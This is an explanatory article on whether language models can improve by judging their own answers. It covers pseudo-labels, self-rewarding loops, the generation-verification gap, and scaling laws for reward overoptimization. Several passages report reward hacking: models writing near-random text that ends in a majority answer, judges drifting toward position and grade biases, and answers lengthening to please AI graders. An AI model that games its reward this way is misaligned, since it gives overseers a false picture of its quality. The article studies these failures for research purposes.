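# Can an AI judge its own improvement? Self-evaluation without human feedback and the risk of model collapse

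## How an AI can train on its own judgements

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, gets most of its ability from predicting text that people wrote. Developers then improve it with feedback. Much of this feedback used to come from people, who wrote sample answers or picked the better of two answers from the model. Human feedback is slow and expensive to collect, and it becomes less and less informative once the model matches or surpasses the people giving it.

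Those problems have pushed researchers towards self-improvement. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a model that raises its own capabilities over repeated rounds without continuous human supervision. In the most direct version, the model writes answers, judges them itself, trains on the ones it prefers and repeats the process. This is partly circular, and the outcome depends on how often the model's judgements are right and on what training does to the model when they are wrong.

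### One turn of the loop

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. For training purposes, a model is a probability distribution over outputs, which researchers also call a policy. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine these probabilities. Training changes the weights to make some outputs more likely and others less likely.

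The model samples its answers at random, so the same prompt produces different answers on different tries, some better than others. The training loop depends on this variation. Yang, Xerri and colleagues split each turn of the loop into generation (the model writes several candidate answers), reward (something scores them) and optimisation (an algorithm updates the weights).

The kind of update depends on the form of the score. If the score only sorts answers into keep or discard, developers usually fine-tune the model on the kept answers, which means training it further to reproduce them as though a person had written them. If the score ranks answers, an algorithm such as direct preference optimisation raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. If the score is a number, developers usually use reinforcement learning, which treats the number as a reward and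 makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics problems without giving it any correct answers. At each step the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. The most common final answer to each problem became its pseudo-label, which training treated as correct. A solution earned a reward of 1 if it agreed with the pseudo-label and 0 if it did not. If 20 of the 32 solutions agree, the average reward is 0.625, so each majority solution scores 0.375 above average and each of the others 0.625 below it. The update raises or lowers each solution's probability in proportion to that difference, and it does so in the same way even if the majority answer is wrong.

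Voting only works where answers have a short final form that a program can compare. For open-ended requests, the model can act as a judge that scores or compares outputs. In *URPO* (2025), a training method of this kind, the model receives all its candidate answers in a single prompt and writes a list of scores, which serve as the rewards. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026) treats answering and judging as two roles of one model, and compares the model's own labels with labels from an oracle, a reference source that stands in for the truth. The comparison keeps the preference pairs and the update rule the same, so only the source of the labels differs.

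The process is a loop because the updated model then writes the next batch of answers. Yang, Xerri and colleagues exclude methods that generate data once from a fixed model and train on it once. In a loop, each round's training data depends on the previous round's judgements, including any mistakes. The loop can help only if the answers the model selects using its own judgements are better than those it gives on average, a gain known as the generation-verification gap.

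### Rewards, and how far a model moves

A proxy reward is a score that stands in for the quality people actually want. Agreement among 32 solutions is a proxy for correctness, and at first a decent one. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the proxy without raising the quality behind it. When Shafayat and colleagues trained for long enough on one large problem set, agreement rose sharply while accuracy on separate tests fell. The model had learned to maximize agreement by writing near-random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

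Two quantities help researchers follow such changes. The first, entropy, measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. To calculate it, researchers multiply each probability by its logarithm, add up the results and flip the sign. A model split evenly between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit, while one that gives 99% to the first answer has about 0.08 bits. A model with low entropy is confident but may still be wrong. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about every confidence-based reward.

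Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines it as the sum, over all outputs *x*, of *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)), where *P* and *Q* are the two distributions. It is zero when they match. Going from the even split to the 99% model gives about 0.92 bits. Developers often subtract a multiple of this quantity from the reward to penalise movement away from the starting model. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which studied training on feedback from AI rather than people, maximises (1 − β) × reward − β × KL, where the developer sets β between 0 and 1. The penalty is meant to stop the model from drifting towards bad text that scores well. It slows the drift, but it applies to good and bad changes alike. Shafayat and colleagues also used a small KL penalty, and the divergence still jumped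 when accuracy began to fall.

### Two jobs for one score

In these systems, evaluation both supplies the training signal and shows whether the new version is better than the old one. Using one score for both purposes can easily mislead developers about whether the system has improved, even if no individual score is deliberately inflated. Developers may be tempted to do this anyway because the score is already available.

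Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much selection inflates a model's scores. They had models rewrite their own instructions without changing their weights. In each round, a model proposed four rewrites, and the loop scored them on a small selection set of test questions. The best rewrite replaced the current instruction if it scored higher. The researchers also scored instructions on 600 held-out questions. With 16 questions in the selection set, the final score overstated held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. This can happen without any cheating, because every score contains some luck and choosing the highest one favors lucky results as well as better instructions. Weight training is a different setting, but the same statistical problem arises wherever a loop keeps the best of several noisy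 results.

The remedy is to test on held-out questions, which are used neither for training nor for choosing between versions. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and current instructions on 64 such questions removed the average bias, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

An outside measure can also expose a bad signal while the loop is running. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), describes a system called A-Evolve-Training that ran four rounds of further training on a 30-billion-parameter model with no human in the loop. Partway through, new candidates were getting record scores on the system's development metric, but the external score did not change. The system detected this mismatch and began to count a high value on the development metric as evidence against a candidate.

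### What "without human feedback" leaves in place

"Without human feedback" can mean that no person labels each answer or, more strongly, that people contribute no goals, data, tests, rules or anything else. Nearly everything in this literature fits only the weaker sense, though it seems easy to infer the stronger one from a paper's title.

In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, the model never saw a correct answer during training, but the process still relied on human work. The model had already learned from human text, the largest problem set held 17,398 problems taken mostly from a website for competition mathematics, and the researchers chose the voting rule. They also recommend using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training. Yang, Xerri and colleagues' definition of "self" explicitly allows outside verifiers and teacher models, provided the loop runs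 automatically once it starts. Automatic scoring can also rely on human work, since a program that compares an answer with an expert's solution needs an expert to have written that solution.

Yang, Fu and colleagues sort the possibilities into five levels. At L0, a person supplies an answer or judgement for every training item. At L1, people put their criteria into a reusable judge or scoring guide. At L2, the reward comes from another source, such as the model's confidence or the outcome of a game, but the tasks still mostly come from outside. Majority voting on human-written problems belongs at this level. At L3, the system also generates or selects its own tasks and environments within broad human goals. L4 is an idealised loop in which rewards, tasks and the model adapt together, while people only set the intent and safety limits and provide independent oversight.

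### From proof checkers to confidence

The ladder ranks independence from people, not reliability, so L2 can include both the result of a chess game and a model's unverified judgement. Chen and colleagues rank the signals themselves, in what they call a verification hierarchy.

Formal checkers give the most reliable judgements. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules, so a model trained on accepted proofs does not learn from invalid ones. But as Yang, Fu and colleagues point out, the checker cannot confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Running a program against tests is the next most reliable check. Its results are reliable for the cases tested, but a program that passes every test can still be wrong on other cases.

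Learned judges are less reliable than these external checks, whose verdicts do not depend on the model's opinion. Some are reward models, trained to predict which answers people would prefer, and others are language models prompted to grade. A learned judge can assess an essay, which a proof checker cannot, but its verdicts are only as good as its competence, and training against it rewards any answer it wrongly rates highly. The least reliable signals are intrinsic ones, namely the model's confidence, the likelihood of its own text, and agreement among its own answers. They need almost no extra resources but are the easiest to game. Self-judgement relies on learned judges and intrinsic signals. It is attractive because a model can give an opinion on almost any task, while few tasks come with a proof checker.

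Chen and colleagues report that the strength of demonstrated self-improvement follows this order. They call it "a qualitative pattern" rather than a measured law. That caution seems right, because a single annotator sorted the papers, 74% of them date from 2026, and they don't include the leading companies' unpublished work.

One experiment in the survey, the Mirror Loop study, bears on the bottom rung. Models criticised and revised their own text for ten rounds with no outside information, and the amount of new information per round fell by 55%. A single outside check in the third round made it rise again. The study measured how much the text changed rather than how much it improved, and it did not update the models' weights, so the result is suggestive at most.

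Another result in the survey suggests that the hierarchy is not a guarantee. Lin trained models to write code with a reward that actually verified the output, and success rates rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes to near zero. A trustworthy signal removes one source of failure, but the update process can still go wrong by itself.

### Two failures called collapse

"Collapse" has two meanings in this literature. One is model collapse, the loss of rare content, variety and accuracy when successive models train on earlier models' outputs. It can happen without a judge or reward. Each model learns from a finite sample of the previous model's output, so unusual material that the sample misses can be lost permanently. Researchers define even this sense differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, ranging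 from any rise in error on real data to the disappearance of rare cases.

In training collapse, true performance falls sharply within a single reinforcement-learning run, often while the proxy reward is still rising. In Shafayat and colleagues' longest-studied case, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps and then declined. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) traces a similar fall to wrong pseudo-labels. The share of wrong labels grew steadily before the drop, as each round of training reinforced the previous round's errors. When the researchers masked out the wrong labels, performance held steady.

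Papers use different names for the failure within a single training run. *When Self-Belief Misleads* calls it "training collapse" and *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) calls it "policy collapse", but Shafayat and colleagues call it "model collapse". *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also uses "model collapse", in a proposition stating that majority-vote training drives the probability of the answer the model gives most often towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) propose a measurement called the "Model Collapse Step", which also refers to the breakdown of a single run.

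The confusion matters because the remedies differ. Stopping a run early, when accuracy peaks on a small set of problems with known answers, can save a model from training collapse, but it can't restore rare material that disappeared from the training data two models ago. A system that repeats the loop many times, training each model on answers the previous one wrote and chose, risks both problems.

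## Why judging its own answers can teach a model anything

A closed loop receives no new data, so everything the model learns in training comes from the existing system. It is not obvious how the next version could be better than the last.

A model can learn from judging its own answers partly because they vary in quality, so selection can improve them. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and, as judge, accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 54 of the 60 right ones and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. The accepted answers are then 82% right (54 out of 66), a gain of 22 points with no outside information about the questions. If training makes the model reproduce the accepted answers faithfully, its accuracy rises towards 82%.

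Now suppose the judge shares the model's mistakes, which seems likely when one model does both jobs, and accepts 80% of wrong answers. It accepts 54 right answers and 32 wrong ones, so only 63% of the accepted answers are right. If it accepted 90% of wrong answers, the gain would vanish, and above that, filtering would lower the share of right answers.

Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the ratio of the judge's acceptance rate for right answers to its acceptance rate for wrong ones. This ratio is 3 for the first judge and 1.125 for the second. A stricter judge with the same ratio as the first, accepting just 9% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones, would also produce a set that is 82% right, but the model would have to write ten times as many answers to produce a set of the same size.

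### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give this gain, the generation-verification gap, a formal definition. Let *J*(*f*) be the average true quality of the answers that a generator *f* writes. A judge *g* scores the answers, and the scores change their weights, for instance by dropping every answer below a threshold. Then

gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f* reweighted by *g*) − *J*(*f*).

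In self-improvement, *f* and *g* are the same model. The first judge in the example above has a gap of 22 points. A model that is already 99% right can gain one point at most, so the researchers also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement and averages the results. If every question were like the example, the relative gap would be about 0.55, because filtering gains 22 of the 40 available points.

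Researchers can measure the gap before any training, which is useful because training can add gains unrelated to judgement. Two of the models that Song and colleagues trained improved by more than their gap in the first round, because fine-tuning had taught them to write answers in the format the test required.

For the main measurements, Song and colleagues used base models (which have had no training in following instructions) from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer. One method used the probability the model assigned to the label "Correct", another had the model reason in writing before giving a score, and a third ran knockout tournaments between answers. The researchers used known solutions only to measure the results.

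On two sets of mathematics problems, larger models gained from these methods, but the smallest models gained nothing from nearly all of them, even though they solved some of the problems. With written scoring, the relative gap rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computation spent on pre-training. The absolute gap showed no such trend. When the researchers paired different models, the gap widened with a stronger judge and narrowed with a stronger generator, because a stronger generator's errors are harder to spot. Self-improvement strengthens the generator, so the judge must also improve to keep the gap from closing.

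Qwen-2 models answered up to 41% of 3,610 trivia questions correctly, and filtering their answers changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. On 288 four-by-four sudoku puzzles, filtering made almost no difference for Qwen-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters, even though checking a finished grid is in principle much easier than solving one. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 9% of the puzzles, and filtering raised this to 26%. It seems that a given model may be unable to check answers to a task even when checking them is easy in theory.

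On school-level mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar speed in models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The worked example suggests one reason. After the first round, most of the remaining wrong answers are ones the judge has already accepted, so the same judge has little left to remove. Song and colleagues also point to lost variety. Single attempts improved over the rounds, but the chance that at least one of many attempts was right fell, possibly because the models failed to recognise correct answers that they rarely gave.

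All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the sizes at which self-improvement began to work are probably out of date. The definition still holds, as does the reason for measuring the gap separately from the gain after training.

### Recognising a fact before recalling it

Song and colleagues had expected the trivia result. They hypothesised that answering such a question depends only on having learned the fact, so checking adds little. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) show that this is too simple. They distinguish computational gaps, where finding a solution takes more work than checking it, from factual gaps, where recognising an answer is easier than recalling it. They also describe an aesthetic gap, where a model prefers writing that it could not have produced.

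To study the gap between verifying facts and stating them, researchers invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. Every model learned to verify the facts before it learned to state them, and the gap usually closed as both abilities approached their ceiling. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to state the original facts collapsed while the ability to verify them declined more slowly, so the gap reopened. A near-zero gap on trivia may therefore depend on how often the training data covered those particular facts.

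The same pattern appeared in commercial models. For basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the right score about 50% of the time. When asked to check a score, it accepted the correct one 80% of the time and rejected an incorrect one 88% of the time. At these rates, the earlier calculation gives an increase in accuracy from 50% to 87%. That figure is almost certainly too optimistic for self-improvement, because the researchers supplied the wrong scores. Song and colleagues had their models judge their own answers, and a model already finds its own wrong answers plausible. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether training on the verdicts would help.

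They also found a case where recognition is little use as a filter. When they retrained models on a changed fact, the models stated the new answer but still accepted both the old and the new one as correct. If a model accepts both at the same rate, its judgments can't be used to filter out the old answer.

### Sharpening: storing the result of a search

Filtering can select answers that are better than average, but a user could get that benefit without training by sampling many answers each time and keeping the best. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) offers an account of what training adds. A model may contain "hidden knowledge" that takes a lot of computation to reach. Training can store in the weights what the model would otherwise have to find again for every question through search and checking. The paper calls this "sharpening" because it concentrates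 the model's probability on answers the model itself rates highly.

The theory uses the simplest possible judge, the probability that the model assigns to a complete answer. A model can easily fail to produce its own most likely answer. Suppose a model begins with token A 60% of the time and with token B 40% of the time. After A, it spreads its probability evenly over ten continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 6%. After B, it gives one continuation 90%, so that complete answer has a probability of 36%. Greedy decoding, which chooses the likeliest token at each step, starts with A and misses the likeliest answer. Finding the probability of a given answer takes little computation, but finding the likeliest of all possible answers is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

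In the formal setup, the base model is the model before sharpening, and its top answer to a prompt is the complete answer to which it gives the highest probability. A new model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives the base model's top answer a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts. The learning algorithm can draw *n* prompts, sample *N* answers to each from the base model, and use the base model's probability for each sampled answer. Its sample complexity is the total number of sampled answers, *n* × *N*.

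The number of samples needed depends on coverage, meaning how often the base model already produces its top answer. Huang and colleagues define a coverage coefficient *C* as the average of 1/*p* over prompts, where *p* is the probability that the base model produces its top answer. If *p* is 1% on every prompt, *C* is 100, and the algorithm needs about 100 samples per prompt to see the top answer once on average. *C* can grow exponentially with answer length.

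They prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm of this kind needs a number of samples that grows at least in proportion to *C*/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors and a term for the range of models that training can produce. They also prove that a simple method comes close to this limit. Sampling *N* answers to each prompt, keeping the likeliest and fine-tuning the model on the results takes a number of samples proportional to *C*/(δε²), ignoring the same terms. The proof assumes that the trained model can represent the distribution of selected answers. A reinforcement-learning version also requires the top answer to be clearly more likely than the runner-up, but a variant that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid the dependence on *C* for some classes of model.

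These guarantees only cover reaching the model's most likely answer, which may be wrong. Whether likely answers are also good has to be tested. Huang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question and kept the most likely one. On every task they tried, this beat greedy decoding for at least one model. Training a small model, Phi-3.5-Mini, on these answers raised its accuracy over its original greedy answers by 19% on competition mathematics, but by only 2% on school-level problems. They reported the best checkpoint from each training run, so the gains are probably somewhat inflated, for the reason Hu and Tang demonstrated.

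Sometimes more sampling made the answers worse. One cause was a weak base model whose probabilities were a poor guide to correctness. Another was that short answers tend to have higher probabilities, because fewer numbers are multiplied to calculate them. On school-level mathematics, GPT-3.5 lost accuracy because selection favoured short answers that left out the reasoning.

### What the guarantees for repeated rounds cover

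Huang and colleagues' theory covers a single round, in which the base model remains the judge. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses many rounds, each using the current model's log-probability as the reward. Each round draws *n* prompts, samples two answers to each and trains the model to favour the likelier one, with a penalty for changing the model too much. The paper's κ₀, which describes the starting model, is the same quantity as *C*.

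A single round fails on a prompt if the updated model gives its own top answer a probability of one half or less. In the hardest cases, the failure rate is at least on the order of √(κ₀/*n*), again ignoring logarithms and the size of the model class. A model that starts out very unsure of its answers can therefore fail on a constant share of prompts unless *n* is much larger than κ₀.

The result for repeated rounds rests on three assumptions. The class of models must contain the ideal update. The probability of the top answer must never fall below some positive number *c*, on any prompt in any round. And the top answer must always lead the runner-up by a margin γ, measured in log-probability. After *T* rounds, the share of prompts on which the model gives its top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is then at most of the order of

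1/(γδ√*n*) × [1/√*c* + √κ₀/(1 + √(*nc*))^((*T*−1)/2)].

The second term in the square brackets contains the influence of the starting model, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With *n* = 10,000 and *c* = 0.01, each extra round divides it by about 3.3. Fu and colleagues use this to explain why self-rewarding works even when the starting model is poor.

That reading seems too generous. The definition of *c* covers every round, including the starting model, so κ₀ is at most 1/*c*. The shrinking term is therefore no larger than the fixed one, so extra rounds can at most halve the bound. A starting model with very low confidence on even one prompt still weakens the guarantee through *c*, however many rounds follow.

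A more basic limit is that the theorem measures a model's confidence in its own top answer, so a model that is certain of a wrong answer counts as a success, much as in the convergence result for majority voting. Fu and colleagues accept that the early rounds "are not aimed at fitting an external true preference". They prove that the loop settles down under their assumptions, but not that it settles on good answers.

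### The argument that closed loops cannot improve

The data processing inequality turns the opening puzzle into a theorem. The mutual information between two quantities, written *I*(*W*; *X*), measures how much learning one of them reduces uncertainty about the other. If *Y* depends on *W* only through *X*, then

*I*(*W*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*W*; *X*).

The loop produces its answers, verdicts and next set of weights from the model's current weights alone, so it cannot increase the model's information about the world. If the training text neither states nor hints at a person's birthday, the model can guess dates, judge its guesses and train on the ones it rates highest for any number of rounds, and it will still be right only by luck.

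*On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026) uses this inequality in a broader case against closed-loop self-improvement. In Zenil's mathematical model, each new version trains on a mixture of fresh real data, which makes up a share α, and the previous version's output. He argues that the system must eventually rely on its own output to count as autonomous, so α approaches zero. The inequality applies when α is exactly zero. He also argues that model collapse removes rare outputs, which lowers entropy on average, and that random errors accumulate as α shrinks because there is less real data to correct them. He concludes that in a closed loop "no growth in 'intelligence' is possible".

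The first step of this argument is sound, even when a model judges its own answers. The judge's verdicts come from the same weights as the answers, so they add no new information about the world. An outside test can add some, and then the inequality no longer applies in this form.

The conclusion about intelligence doesn't follow, though, because mutual information doesn't measure how well a model performs. In the worked example, accuracy rises from 60% to 82% without any new information, since anyone with the original weights could already have computed every verdict. Falling entropy is an equally poor sign of decline, because sharpening is meant to reduce entropy. If each question has a single wrong answer that competes with the right one, the same improvement lowers entropy from 0.97 bits to 0.68.

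Zenil's theorems also leave out selection, because his update rule trains the model on everything the previous version produces. In a separate remark, he argues that a learned judge would undergo the same collapse and that models would exploit a crude fixed judge. He makes an exception where a formal, executable environment determines what is true. These worries are reasonable, but he doesn't prove that a loop with a partly reliable judge must get worse.

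Zenil suggests combining language models with symbolic methods that build and run programs, and argues that this escapes the data processing inequality. But the inequality covers every kind of data processing, including running a program on the same data. The program cannot add mutual information either, unless it brings in new data or assumptions. Running it can surely still be useful, so it must add something that mutual information does not measure.

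### What a learner with limited computation can gain

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) try to define that missing quantity. They trace the puzzle to classical information theory's assumption that an observer has unlimited computation. Such an observer learns nothing from a chess game between perfect players, because the rules already determine the best moves. A real learner can know the rules and still be unable to play well. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, started from the rules and ended up with megabytes of useful structure in its weights.

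Their measure is based on the program that gives the shortest total description of the data among those that run within a time limit *T*. The total is the length of the program plus the bits still needed to specify the data once the program is known. The program's length is the epiplexity, the structure that a learner with this time limit can extract. The remaining bits are the time-bounded entropy, which looks random to that learner even if a simple rule produced it.

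Computation alone can increase both quantities. Finzi and colleagues prove this most clearly for apparent randomness. A pseudorandom generator turns *k* random bits into a longer string of *n* bits, which raises the time-bounded entropy by nearly *n* − *k* for an observer restricted to efficient methods. Their theorem about structure is much weaker. It shows that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, the epiplexity of some data grows at least logarithmically with their size.

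The evidence that computation can create learnable structure comes mainly from experiments. In one, researchers took rows of 64 cells, each on or off, and applied a fixed rule 48 times to update every cell from its own state and those of its two neighbours. They then trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Under rule 15 the models quickly learned a simple pattern, and under rule 30 they learned nothing. Under rule 54 they kept improving, and the data had high epiplexity. The three programs were almost equally short and took the same amount of computation, so computation can create something to learn but doesn't always do so.

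This answers the broad claim that a closed system can never gain usable knowledge. The narrower theorem still holds, so a model cannot recover a birthday that is missing from its data. But it can learn to work out the product of two long numbers, because the rules of arithmetic already determine the answer.

The reply is also not enough to defend self-judgement. Finzi and colleagues warn that epiplexity does not guarantee usefulness on any particular task. In their experiment, an exact rule generated the data, so every training example was correct. A language model makes mistakes when it works out the consequences of what it knows, so more computation produces more wrong answers as well as more right ones. Whether training on these answers helps still depends on how much more often the judge accepts right answers than wrong ones.

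## Training a model on grades it gives itself

The most flexible way to get a judgement from a language model is to ask it to score an answer or pick the better of two. In an early example, *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic trained an assistant to be less harmful without any human labels for harmful answers. People wrote a short list of principles, and a language model used them to revise answers and to choose the better answer from each pair. The researchers trained a separate reward model on those choices, and it supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning. They wanted AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, even once these exceed human performance. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* later found that preference labels from AI worked about as well as labels from people on the tasks it tested.

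### One model in both roles

In those methods, the judge normally stayed the same while the assistant improved. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave both jobs to one model so that the judge would keep learning too. They hoped to remove the limit that a fixed reward model, trained once on human preferences, places on the assistant.

The researchers began with Llama 2 70B, an open model that had not been trained to follow instructions. They took 3,200 requests with good human answers from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations in which volunteers wrote and ranked answers. They also needed examples of judging, but Open Assistant contained rankings and no written judgements. So they had a model write judgements and kept the 1,630 whose scores agreed with the human ranking. Fine-tuning on both sets produced the first model in the series.

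The judging prompt awards up to five points, one each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The model writes a short justification and then the total. Before any training on judging examples, the model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of answer pairs with this prompt, but on only 26.6% with another prompt that described five levels of quality as a multiple choice. The second figure is below the roughly 50% that guessing would give, presumably because tied scores counted as errors.

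In each round, a separate, unchanging model wrote new requests in the style of the human examples. The model in training wrote four answers to each request and graded every answer three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades became a preference pair, unless they tied.

Direct preference optimisation turned these pairs into an update. Let *y*₊ be the preferred answer, *y*₋ the rejected one, π the model in training and π₀ the model at the start of the round. Training lowers the loss

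−log σ(β × [log(π(*y*₊)/π₀(*y*₊)) − log(π(*y*₋)/π₀(*y*₋))]),

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) and Yuan and colleagues set β to 0.1. At first π equals π₀, the bracket is zero and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.63. Only the order of the grades enters the formula, so a pair graded 5 and 1 has the same effect as a pair graded 5 and 4.

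Yuan and colleagues ran two rounds of training on pairs of answers the model had judged itself, with 3,964 pairs in the first round and 6,942 in the second. GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's 9.9% of the time before these rounds, 15.4% after the first and 20.4% after the second. The researchers also compared answers to 50 requests themselves, without knowing which model wrote which, and their votes agreed with the trend.

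The model also became a slightly better judge. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7% over the two rounds. But the initial judging examples had already raised it from 65.1% to 78.7%, so human rankings account for 13.6 points of the improvement and the loop for only 3.

Some of the rise in the win rate may reflect longer answers, since average length more than doubled over the two rounds and AI judges tend to favour long answers. Accuracy on school-level mathematics fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. The process also did not rely only on the model's own grades, because the researchers used another company's model, Claude 2, to compare checkpoints and decide when to stop each round.

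### Judging the judgements

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tried to train the model's judging directly, on the theory that answers soon stop improving if the judge does not improve too. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote seven answers to each request and eleven judgements of each answer. The researchers picked the answer whose grades varied most and had the same model, acting as a "meta-judge", compare its judgements of that answer in pairs and choose the more accurate. The best and worst judgements became a preference pair for training the judge.

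The researchers also countered the growth in length. They chose the shortest of the answers graded near the top as the preferred answer, and the longest of those graded near the bottom as the rejected one.

After four rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo had risen from 22.9% to 39.4%. Without the meta-judge, the same procedure reached 35.5%, so most of the gain did not depend on grading the model's judgements.

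The meta-judge soon developed strong biases. It chose the judgement with the higher grade 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. When two judgements gave the same grade, it chose the one shown first 88% of the time, up from 48%. The judge trained on these choices then gave higher grades to answers by the original model, which had not changed. Its average grade for them rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of five.

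Training uses only the order of the grades, so raising them all equally would do no harm. But near the maximum, good and mediocre answers receive almost the same grade. The judge began giving grades such as 4.75 and 4.9, which preserved some distinctions even though the instructions called for whole numbers. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and they say the meta-judge's preference for the first position prevented further progress in the third.

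Both methods date from 2024 and used models far weaker than current ones. Later work tried to make the grades more reliable. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) had the model judge each step of a solution, because the earlier methods did poorly on mathematics. Another method, CREAM, compares how successive versions of the model rank the same answers and weights the training by how closely the rankings agree.

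*Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, from November 2026, examines when such loops improve a model and when they make it worse. It measures "self-reward fidelity". For yes-or-no verdicts, this is how often the model's verdicts on its own current answers match those of an oracle, here GPT-5. In a test on safety-related requests, Llama-3.1-8B started with a fidelity of 84.8%, and three rounds raised its answer quality from 89.9% to 92.2%. When the researchers flipped enough correct verdicts to lower the starting fidelity to 72.1%, three rounds reduced answer quality by 13.3 points.

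They compared two runs with the same corrupted first round to find out how much of this damage came from the changing judge. Quality fell by another 12.8 points when the judge kept changing with the model, but by only 0.1 when the judge was a frozen copy. Label errors did most of their harm by making the next round's judge worse.

### How far a model can follow a fixed judge

Freezing the judge stops this feedback, but a fixed judge still has blind spots that a model can learn to exploit during training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised a language model against these imperfect copies. At every stage they could check the gold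 score, which they treated as the true quality.

They used two methods of optimisation. Best-of-*n* sampling draws *n* answers and keeps the one that the copy rates highest, while reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the copy's own score kept rising much further. Gao and colleagues expressed the gold score *R* as a function of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

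*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*,

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

Here *R* is the gain over the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data separately for each method. Roughly, α describes the early gain and β how quickly the judge's errors reduce it. The formulas are empirical, but the researchers chose the first one using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the scores for up to 60,000.

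The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-*n* this gives α − 2β*d* = 0, so the best distance is *d* = α/(2β) and the gain there is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning it gives α − β log *d* − β = 0, so *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and the gain is β times that distance. If α is three times β, reinforcement learning works best at *d* ≈ 7.4. The gain falls to zero by *d* ≈ 20, and beyond that the model is worse than when it started. A slightly better judge helps a lot, since cutting β by a quarter moves the peak from 7.4 to about 20.

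Gao and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap between the scores. The first is random error in the judge's scores, which rewards luck, as in Hu and Tang's experiment. If true quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, half of any gain in the judge's score is real. This error wastes effort but cannot make true quality fall. The second reason, which probably explains the fall, is that some answers are unlike any in the judge's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the judge may keep rewarding length well after extra text has stopped helping.

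A KL penalty did not raise the peak in these experiments. It had a similar effect to stopping training earlier, though the researchers warn that this may depend on the training settings. They also calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, having people supply new labels and train a new judge *k* times during training adds β*d* log *k* to the final score. A self-rewarding model gets a new judge every round but no new labels from people, so it cannot count on this benefit.

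The same kind of curve appears in direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula used for reinforcement learning also fits the win rates of models trained this way, as judged by GPT-4.

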